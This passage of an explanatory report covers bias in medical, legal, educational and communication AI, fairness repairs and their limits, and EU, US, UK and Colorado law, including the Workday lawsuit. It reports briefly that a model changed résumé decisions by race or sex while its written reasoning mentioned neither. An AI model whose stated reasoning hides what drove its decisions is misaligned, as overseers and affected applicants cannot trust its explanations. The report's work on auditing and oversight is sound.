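The benefit appears much smaller in the counts than in the headline figures, and for glaucoma the gap grew slightly. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs. Either way, the new method missed fewer cases in every group. In the main skin test, it missed 46 of 379 cancers, down from 64. For glaucoma, it still missed 521 of 721 cases, which makes it a poor screening tool for any group.

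The skin results also rest on few patients. The test images included only eight cancers in men aged 40 or under, so finding one more raises that group's detection rate by 12.5 percentage points. The groups differed in age and sex but not skin colour, so the test doesn't show whether the method helps patients with dark skin.

A much simpler method, giving more weight to some groups' examples during training, did nearly as well, with a gap of 28 points and the same AUC of 0.97. Other methods made things worse. One that tries to make a glaucoma model fair by age, sex and race in turn widened the gap from 41 to 66 points and lowered the AUC to 0.67. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) found that whether a repair for one characteristic carries over to another depends heavily on how balanced the groups are.

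Training a model further without addressing fairness can make it less fair, even as its overall accuracy improves. When Zhang, Dunn and colleagues gave eight existing models ordinary extra training on skin images, all eight became more accurate overall, but the detection gap widened in seven.

A repair can also improve one measure and worsen another. AuntMinnieEurope describes a pneumonia model whose developers balanced the sexes in the training data and trained the model to rely less on sex. This reduced some differences between the sexes and largely preserved accuracy. But pneumonia detection improved more in men than in women, which widened the gap in detection between them.

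Many repairs work only on data from the place where they were developed. Lab Manager reports that researchers retrained medical imaging models to be fairer, but the gaps reappeared when they tested the models on patients from other hospitals. The new skin cancer method kept part of its benefit on the separate image collection, but a hospital still needs to test it on its own patients.

### Telling a language model to be fair

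Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest way to repair an LLM, and hospitals can do it without the developer's help. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) tested such an instruction on a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. The instruction told the model not to base its predictions on age, sex or ethnicity. Another version of the prompt added the record of a similar past patient whom the model had misjudged, along with the correct outcome.

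The gaps in the table are differences, in percentage points, in the share of deaths the model failed to predict.

| Prompt | AUC | Men and women | White and Black | White and "other" | Under 60 and older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.806 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 18.0 |
| With the instruction | 0.791 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 16.4 |
| With a similar past case | 0.873 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 12.6 |

The instruction narrowed three of these gaps and widened the one between white and Black patients. It also made the model miss more deaths among men, women, white patients and Black patients, so the gap between the sexes shrank partly because the model became worse for both.

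The past cases seem to have helped much more, but the published figures can't all describe the same predictions. The model reportedly caught 85% of deaths overall, yet it missed about 26% among both men and women. The method may also use race openly. In one example, the model lowered its estimate of an Asian man's risk of death from 55% to 45% because of past overestimates for non-white patients.

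Anti-bias instructions that work in a simple test can fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had LLMs decide which job applicants to interview and gave them four warnings against bias. With a short prompt, interview rates were almost the same across groups. When the researchers added details such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black and female applicants.

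No similar study seems to have tested hospital prompts, but warnings about stereotypes also backfired in most of the clinical teams of models described earlier. Giving each copy of the model a different version of the patient sometimes worked better.

### Removing labels and editing the model

A model may still infer race from other details after race is removed from its input. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, several models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole gap.

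Karvonen and Marks then edited the models themselves. They recorded the models' internal activations on texts about Black people and texts about white people, and calculated the difference between the two averages. While a model read a résumé, they shifted its activations along the direction of that difference to the midpoint between the averages. They did the same for sex. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, including the one with colleges, which suggests that the models had inferred race.

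The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that rents a commercial model cannot do it. A medical version would have to preserve the facts about sex that a diagnosis may depend on.

### Training a language model on the task

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested further training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights. They trained it on about 117,000 children's emergency cases labelled with the triage levels nurses had assigned. They then added one detail at a time, such as the family's insurance or housing, to 352 cases and instructed the models in the prompt to ignore such details.

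The original model changed its answer in 16.0% of comparisons despite this instruction, and the trained model did so in 5.3%. Larger models and medical models weren't reliably better. One medical model with 27 billion parameters changed 41% of its answers.

Some of these changes have little to do with identity. Adding that the family spoke English changed 6.3% of the trained model's answers, slightly more than adding that they needed an interpreter. The direction of the changes is more informative. The original model tended to rate a child as less urgent if the record mentioned stable housing and more urgent if it mentioned homelessness. The net downgrade rate (downgrades minus upgrades) differed between these two labels by about 31 percentage points before training and about 4 points after.

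The trained model still reacted to new information. When the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, it raised the urgency in every case, while the original model did so in 86% of cases. This shows that the trained model responds to obvious danger, but not that its ordinary triage decisions are correct. Because it learned from nurses' decisions, it may also have copied any bias in them.

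Waiting for a better general model is less certain to fix bias. HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* (2026) reports that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models built to reason before answering, still reproduced racial and gender stereotypes in medical scenarios.

### Relying on people to catch the errors

Experiments suggest that doctors are poor at correcting a biased model, so the common assurance from hospitals that a doctor makes the final decision may offer little protection. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 US clinicians diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by about 3 points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11 points.

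The researchers also tried a common safeguard, showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased model, this recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, a gain that may be due to chance. The clinicians reviewed the cases online. They might be more careful with real patients, but they would also have less time.

A model's written explanation of its decision may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which a model changed its decision when only the applicant's race or sex changed, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

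Changing how a biased model words its advice may keep it from biasing people's decisions. In a 2022 experiment by Hammaad Adam and colleagues, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a man in a mental health crisis. A biased model that recommended calling the police for Black or Muslim men influenced both groups. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. A hospital could make this change cheaply, but nobody seems to have tested it in real emergency calls.

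Even a fair model can widen the gap in doctors' accuracy between patient groups. In 2024 Matthew Groh and colleagues gave doctors help from a model designed to be equally accurate on light and dark skin. Both dermatologists and general doctors became more accurate, but general doctors improved more on light skin than on dark, which widened the gap in their accuracy. Zhang, Dunn and colleagues put the increase at five percentage points, which an audit of the model alone would have missed.

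Human judgment is an imperfect standard. Iscoe and colleagues (2026) found that a model for diagnosing urinary tract infections made fewer errors across groups than physicians were estimated to make, but its accuracy varied between groups about as much as theirs. Sending every case to a doctor could therefore add errors without making accuracy more equal between groups.

Using another LLM to choose which answers people review doesn't solve the problem yet. Ansari and colleagues had four models look for bias in chatbot answers that experts had already judged. On GPT-4's answers, only 13 to 26% of the models' warnings were correct, so reviewers would read roughly three to seven false alarms for each biased answer they found. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

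### Withdrawing the system

Sometimes the best repair is to stop using the system. After users complained about Twitter's automatic photo cropping, company employees Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra recommended removing it rather than adjusting it until it chose Black and white faces equally often (*Image Cropping on Twitter*, 2021).

Twitter's cropping program scored every part of a photograph for how likely people were to look at it, then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. Even a slight preference could therefore determine the crop. If one face scored 51 and another 49, the program centred on the first. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the program favoured white people, departing from equal treatment by 7% among women and 2% among men. The company concluded that even a perfectly balanced program would take away people's choice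 of how to present themselves.

In May 2021 Twitter announced that its phone apps were showing photographs with standard proportions in full, with an accurate preview before posting. This eliminated any gap in how those photographs were cropped. It also made the feed less uniform, which a social network can easily accept. But a hospital that withdraws a triage tool has to consider whether the staff who replace it will be any fairer.

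Twitter had tested its cropping program only for bias by race and sex. It then released the program's code and, in July 2021, offered prizes of up to $3,500 to people who found other harms in it. It called this a bias bounty, after the rewards that companies pay for finding security flaws. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the program favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

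The contest showed that outsiders can quickly find problems a company has not thought to test for. But Twitter had already stopped most automatic cropping, so little was left to repair. The contest therefore doesn't show whether a company would act on such findings about a product it still needed. *Critique on “Image Cropping on Twitter”* points out that Google, Apple, Adobe and Facebook also used automatic cropping. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of the team that had run the contest.

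## What the law requires of developers, deployers and regulators

No law required Twitter to test its cropping program or withdraw it. The law restricts hospitals, courts and schools more, but how much more depends on the country, and the rules are changing quickly. In 2026 the European Union postponed its main requirements on bias, and Colorado repealed a similar law before it took effect. US federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing one of the two main kinds of discrimination case.

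### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. For example, an AI grader might give a student a lower mark because they are Black. A matched-input test can provide evidence of this.

Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without enough justification. The American care score did not use patients' race as an input, so its bias was a form of disparate impact. Evidence of disparate impact usually comes from impact ratios and outcome audits.

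A disparate impact claim in American employment law has three steps. The applicant first shows that a practice selects one group less often. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well and done less harm. An auditor can therefore help an applicant more by finding such an alternative than by only measuring the gap.

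### Which systems are high-risk in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list in the Act, or if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside check before sale.

| Field | High-risk | Usually not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Most diagnostic software; triage of emergency patients; deciding who gets public healthcare | Scheduling; plain transcription of a doctor's dictation |
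| Law | Helping judges to research facts and law or apply the law to a case; helping law enforcement to assess the risk of reoffending | Removing names from judgments; other court administration |
| Education | Admissions; marking; choosing a student's level of education; detecting cheating during tests | Timetabling |
| Communication | Nothing on the list | Translation, speech recognition, content moderation, general chatbots |

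It is unclear whether some tools must meet the Act's requirements for listed systems. The Act lists software that detects cheating "during tests", which may not include a detector that a university runs on essays written at home. A listed system can also be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. The Act's introduction gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task, so a program that translates a witness's letter for a court might be exempt, although a mistranslation could change the verdict.

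The Act bans a few uses outright. Since February 2025, nobody may use AI to predict, based solely on a person's profile or personality traits, whether they will commit a crime.

### When the EU duties start

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, because technical standards and national systems for checking compliance were late. National Law Review reports that the start date for listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

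According to the compliance company Modulos, systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A private university could therefore keep using an old essay grader indefinitely without complying. If the developer replaces the language model inside it, someone will have to decide whether that counts as a significant change. It probably should, since Facchini's repeated audits found that a successor model can have very different biases.

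### What developers and deployers will have to do

The developer of an essay grader will have to examine its training and test data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also identify gaps in the data. The data must be representative enough of the students the system will grade, and suit the place where the school will use the system. A developer would struggle to defend a grader trained only on native speakers' essays if it sold the grader to schools with many recent immigrants.

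The Act does not specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable, so two developers could test the same essay grader and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is fair. For most listed uses, including essay grading, the developer checks its own compliance and needs no outside assessment before sale. High-risk medical devices, by contrast, need assessment by a notified body.

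The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the developer and the regulator. Before starting most listed uses, public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must also assess the effects on people's rights.

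These duties don't require a hospital or school to calculate error rates for each group. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but many outcome audits need records that go back further. For example, an audit of a score that predicts a patient's costs over a year must compare the score with that year's actual costs. A deployer that wants to check its system for fairness should keep the logs longer, as far as privacy law allows.

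If a system breaks the rules, its developer must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. National regulators, unlike independent researchers, have the right to inspect the documentation and the training and test data. They can also demand the source code if other checks are not enough. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

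### Who can sue in Europe

The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator and, for most listed uses, ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision, but it gives them no right to compensation. A student who failed because of a biased AI grader would have to seek compensation under equality law, which in race cases covers education and healthcare as well as jobs. Once the student presents facts that suggest discrimination, the school must prove that it did not discriminate. The student may still struggle to get those facts from a single mark.

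New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system could use them to claim compensation from the developer, but discrimination alone does not count as damage.

Data protection law may also apply to some developers. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, was itself making an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on its score to accept or refuse a customer. A company that scores patients or students for other organisations could face the same argument. It would have a weak defence in saying that a human made the final decision if that human nearly always followed the score.

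### Permission to use sensitive data

EU limits on data about ethnicity, health and similar characteristics hampered the Dutch student finance audits. The AI Act originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. The AI Omnibus extended this permission to deployers of those systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The EU explains that a deployer's actions can also cause bias, giving the example of a tool that assesses applications for public permits.

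artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, which reproduces the new rule, shows that it allows the processing only exceptionally and where "strictly necessary". An organisation must first establish that other data, such as anonymous or artificial records, would not be enough. It must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and may not pass them on to others. That last condition protects privacy but could make it harder to hire an outside auditor. The rule also permits bias testing without requiring it, so an agency that prefers not to know has no new reason to look.

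### Communication tools and large platforms

The AI Act does not require most translation and speech recognition tools to work equally well for everyone. Developers of general-purpose models must document, where applicable, how they looked for bias in the training data, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office if it asks. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For example, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, but a Swahili speaker would not learn from this whether anyone has tested the chatbot in Swahili.

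The Digital Services Act also places further duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and take account of differences between regions and languages. They must act on those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can inspect them and fine them up to 6% of turnover, and approved researchers can request internal data.

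Users can demand reasons when a platform removes a post, appeal against the decision and seek compensation for harm caused by a breach of the Act. But the risk assessment covers only risks within the EU, so the Act does not require a platform to improve its Burmese filter to protect people in Myanmar.

In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over moderation. Federal law imposes no general duty to test a filter for bias, and if a filter wrongly removes a user's posts because of their dialect, the user would have little chance of winning in court.

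### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In January 2025 the EEOC, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, took down its guidance on AI in hiring. In April, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December, the Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, which bans race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) points out that none of this changed Title VII, the employment discrimination statute, so job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

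Patients and students are worse off because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, which left disparate-impact claims to federal agencies. Suppose a school district uses an automated grader that takes two points off essays in African American English. A family could win a Title VI suit only by proving that the district intended to discriminate, for instance by keeping the grader because of its effect on Black students. If the agencies didn't act either, the family would have to look to state law.

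Defendants have a similar problem, because the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids intentional discrimination but not disparate impact. In 2016 Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS on other grounds, arguing that he could not test the score's accuracy because its workings were a trade secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him. It allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and required that they receive a written warning about the tool's limits, including studies that questioned how it rated minority defendants. The ruling did not require anyone to measure or repair possible bias.

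### What American hospitals must look for

Hospitals have a more specific duty under section 92.210 of the federal health regulations, which forbids them to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers simple formulas as well as AI. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule applies to healthcare organisations that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals.

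Section 92.210 still appears to be in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down gender identity provisions in the same regulations. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists the affected sections and confirms that the others remain valid. Section 92.210 is not on the list, and the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, still included it in July 2026.

Under the duty to look for risky tools, a hospital would have found the old kidney formula but probably not the race bias in the care score, because only the formula used race as an input. Using the score might still have broken the general ban on discrimination, but the hospital would have had to find the bias another way. The duty also covers many tools that use age or sex for good medical reasons, so a hospital that searches only for the listed inputs could spend most of its effort on sound tools and miss one that relies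 on a bad proxy.

The law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that the Section 1557 rule sets no schedule for checks. The rule excludes tools for scheduling and medical coding. Small hospitals must comply too, but an organisation's size and resources affect which efforts count as reasonable, according to a health department explanation quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *HHS Extends the Antidiscrimination Provisions of the Affordable Care Act*. The department's civil rights office can investigate complaints and begin the process of cutting off federal money.

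Other sections of the regulations require a qualified human translator to review machine translations that hospitals use for texts where accuracy is essential, such as instructions for taking a medicine. They also require hospitals to communicate as effectively with disabled patients as with others, so a hospital whose automated phone line cannot understand people with dysarthria should give them another way to get through.

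### Whether developers must tell hospitals about bias

A federal rule completed in 2023 requires developers of certified health record software to provide 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply with it, including how they built and tested the tool and tried to make it fair. Without such disclosure, a hospital can't easily check a tool. The California Attorney General (2026) compares these disclosures, called "model cards," to nutrition labels.

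The federal office for health information technology (ONC) has proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would drop the model card requirements completely, according to its official page on the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office argues nobody has shown the cards to be useful in practice and cites the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation.

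HTI-5 was still a proposal in August 2026, when The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) criticised it. Developers must provide the information until a final rule takes effect. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* gives no extra transition period for removing this duty, so it would end on the day the final rule took effect. Hospitals would still have to look for discrimination under Section 92.210, but they would have to get the necessary information through their contracts. That is easier for a large hospital group than for the small rural hospitals that already test least.

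The FDA reviews many AI products that count as medical devices before they go on sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended testing them on relevant patient groups, but such guidance is not binding.

### Colorado's repeal and what replaces it

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against bias in AI. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law also required annual impact assessments, and that critics said it would hold back innovation. The law was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and the governor signed its repeal on 14 May.

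The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. It mainly requires organisations to share information and does not require them to test for bias.

- Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, its known limitations and any update likely to affect its results.
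- Deployers must tell people that they use the system. If the decision goes against someone, they must explain the system's role within 30 days.
- That person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a trained human reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

The duty to disclose "known limitations" covers only problems the developer has found, so a developer that never tests its system on older applicants has nothing to report. Human review won't fill this gap, because a reviewer sees only one application at a time.

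Colorado's law covers any system whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. This makes it broader in one respect than New York City's rule on hiring tools, which many employers avoid by saying that people make the decision. But Colorado's list of covered decisions omits bail and sentencing, and the law excludes content moderation and classroom personalisation. Most of its duties also don't apply to medical devices overseen by the FDA, or to hospitals except when they make decisions about jobs. Hospitals only have to give patients a general notice, plus some details if a system helps decide who gets financial assistance.

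Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, organisations usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year and assumed it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests that this will uncover few violations.

### Who pays when a tool discriminates

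Colorado's new law may have more effect on contracts. It allows people to sue developers as well as deployers under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide the fault between them. For example, if a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault, a contract clause that makes the employer pay the developer's $70,000 is void. The developer can still buy insurance. It can also keep such a clause for cases where the employer used the tool in a way the developer did not intend, provided the developer supplied the required documents.

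The ban on shifting liability gives both vendors and the organizations that use their models a financial reason to prevent discrimination. Without it, a powerful vendor could make every hospital or employer accept all the risk, even though only the vendor can retrain the model. The law exempts hospitals from some sections, but not the one on liability, so the ban may apply to them too.

The main test of a vendor's liability under federal law is a case against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and got none, often being rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Title VII applies to employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

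In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let his disparate-impact claims continue. She reasoned that Workday's software had allegedly taken part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", she wrote, as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. But the employment law blog Law and the Workplace says the ruling would not cover a company that supplies spreadsheet software an employer uses to sort applicants unfairly, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

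One objection is that an agent normally works under someone's control, but employers cannot see how Workday's models reach their results. Chang replies that employers still have the right to control the service, because they can switch features off, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. The law has never required them to use that right. This seems the better view, because otherwise a vendor could escape liability by making its software harder to understand.

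In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, and a claim that its software uses gaps in a person's work history as a proxy for disability. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

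On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age because the data do not include it. Workday also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that used the disputed features and nearly 500 that did not.

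The last argument is weak, because people join such a case after employers turn them down. Those who joined would all report rejection or silence even if a tool had raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 80% to 90%, just as they would have without the increase. The missing data are a more serious problem, because the applicants have to prove disparate impact with statistics about groups.

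The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants may have to sue separately, and few could afford the statistical work. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. A victory for the applicants would not automatically make the developer of a triage or essay-grading tool liable, because these laws cover employment. But other courts might adopt the same reasoning about delegated decisions.

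### The UK's duty to find out

The UK has no general AI law, but the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 applies to AI used by public bodies in England, Scotland and Wales, such as NHS hospitals, state schools and police forces. In all their work, these bodies must properly consider the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equal opportunity.

In 2020, the Court of Appeal decided a challenge by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, to South Wales Police's use of live face recognition in public places. The software's manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data, which it considered commercially confidential. The court ruled that the police had broken the equality duty because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent tests, that the software was not unacceptably biased by race or sex. It did not find that the software was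 biased.

This goes further than Section 92.210, because a public body must check a tool even if it doesn't use race as an input. A hospital also can't use the vendor's secrecy as an excuse for not checking. If the vendor won't share its data, the hospital can test the tool on its own patients or choose another tool.

However, the duty concerns how a public body reaches its decisions, not the result. A school that carefully studies an AI grader's bias and decides to keep using the grader may have complied, although individual students could still sue for discrimination. Courts are exempt when they act judicially, and private developers are covered only if they carry out public functions. People enforce the duty by asking a court to review the public body's decision. This is expensive, and they must usually apply within three months. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the national regulator,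 can also enforce the duty.

### Responsibilities by field

| Field | Developer | Deployer | Regulator | Person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | EU: test data for bias, from December 2027 (listed uses) or August 2028 (medical devices). US: provide model cards with certified record software | EU: monitor high-risk systems, from the same dates. US: look for tools that use race, sex and similar inputs, and reduce the risk. UK: NHS bodies must check for bias | EU: can inspect data and order repairs. US: health department can investigate and cut funding | EU and UK: can sue for discrimination. US: mainly for intentional discrimination |
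| Law | EU: test data for bias, from December 2027. US: no general federal duty | EU: monitor, and assess effects on rights before use. Wisconsin: courts must warn judges about COMPAS. UK: police must check for bias, but courts acting judicially are exempt | EU: can inspect data. US: no regulator dedicated to risk scores | US: can appeal a sentence, but disparate impact alone is not enough under the Constitution |
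| Education | EU: test data for bias, from December 2027. Colorado: document tools for decisions such as admissions, from January 2027 | EU: monitor; public schools must also assess effects on rights. Colorado: explain adverse decisions. UK: state schools must check for bias | EU: can inspect data. Colorado: Attorney General enforces. US: federal agencies now give disparate impact low priority | EU and UK: can sue for discrimination. US: under Title VI, only for intentional discrimination |
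| Communication | EU: disclose chatbots and document general-purpose models; no general duty to serve all groups equally well | EU: largest platforms must assess risks and pay for a yearly audit. US: hospitals must have a person check critical translations | EU: Commission can inspect and fine the largest platforms. US: no general regulator of moderation | EU: can appeal against removal of a post and seek compensation. US: Section 230 blocks most claims over moderation |

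## Arguments over who should monitor and repair these systems

The law divides duties among developers, deployers and regulators, but nobody has everything needed to find and repair a biased system. Deployers see how the system affects patients or students, but they usually have to rely on the developer, who rarely sees those effects, to change the model. A person harmed by the system sees only the decision in their own case and can't tell whether other people got better ones.

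Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant that marks emergency patients as urgent or routine. The vendor built it on a language model rented from a larger AI company, so the assistant has two developers. Of the 200 patients a week who need urgent care, 20 need an interpreter. The assistant wrongly marks as routine 5% of urgent patients who speak English and 6% of those who need an interpreter. Then the AI company replaces the model overnight. The assistant looks the same, but it now misses 12% of the urgent patients who need an interpreter.

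If a new version of the assistant missed 12% of the patients it should catch, up from 6%, it would miss about one more patient a week, which staff are unlikely to notice. To detect this increase reliably, the hospital would need about 350 of these patients from before the change and 350 from after it, so it would have to wait about 18 weeks. By then the new version would have missed about 21 patients whom the old one would have caught.

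### The problem of many hands

Political theorists call this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, applied the phrase to cases where so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He thought blaming whoever is in charge, or everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility.

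In the hospital case, the AI company can point out that its new model is better on average. The vendor changed nothing, nobody warned the hospital, and the nurse followed the rating on the screen. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, judges such excuses by asking whether someone's act or omission helped cause the harm, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse for people who should have known better. The hospital's managers could not have foreseen this particular change, but they should have expected some change because AI companies replace models so often. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because accepting it for one person would mean accepting it for everyone else.

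He proposes appointing people in advance to look for faults in how an organisation works and get them corrected. These people need both independence and inside knowledge, which tend to conflict because people learn most about an organisation by working closely with it. The hospital could, for example, give one doctor the job of checking the assistant after every change and the authority to switch it off.

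*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits a 1996 paper in which Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability for computer systems: many hands (responsibility spread across many people), treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. The last is still common. Facchini found that Google's terms let the company discontinue any of the interfaces through which customers use its models, at any time and without liability.

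### Developers, because they control the model

The business ethicist Kirsten Martin argued in 2019 that a firm is responsible for the algorithms it develops even if nobody can trace how they reach their results. A practical reason to hold developers responsible is that their repairs can reach every customer, while a hospital can only work around the fault. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, a biomedical scientist described software that missed some cell abnormalities in minority patients, so staff had to double-check everything. A developer in the same study found a skew towards elderly patients and retrained the system on balanced data, but warned that the bias could return without further updates.

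Doctors' organisations have an interest in this argument because doctors may otherwise be blamed. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association wants separate duties for physicians, developers and the organisations that use the tools. The association objects to expecting physicians to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

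However, the AI company in the example may not know that anyone uses its model to sort emergency patients. Small vendors may also lack the money for this work. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* describes the cost of a dedicated ethics team as prohibitive for small and medium-sized firms. Still, the vendor has less of an excuse than the AI company because it chose to sell the model for triage. It can test the model on a few hundred patients who need interpreters without an ethics team, and it can require hospitals to send back anonymous results as a condition of sale.

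### Deployers, because they choose the use

Even a good model can be wrong for a particular hospital, and only the hospital decides whether to use it there. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that the leaders who buy, deploy and monitor AI tools have the most direct leverage over whether those tools widen disparities. The hospital with the triage assistant could apply the four imperatives like this:

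- **Govern before you deploy.** Decide before buying the assistant who will test it and who can switch it off.
- **Demand transparency from vendors.** Require notice of every model change in the contract.
- **Build equity into clinical workflows.** Have an interpreter ready before a nurse relies on the rating.
- **Make disparities visible.** Report missed urgent cases by language every month.

Runquist offers a checklist to use before buying a tool and sample contract clauses, and acknowledges that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence* adds that hospitals should check whether all groups have equal access to a tool, as well as equal results from it. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the health lawyer Alaap Shah says a hospital can't escape these duties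 by buying the tool from someone else.

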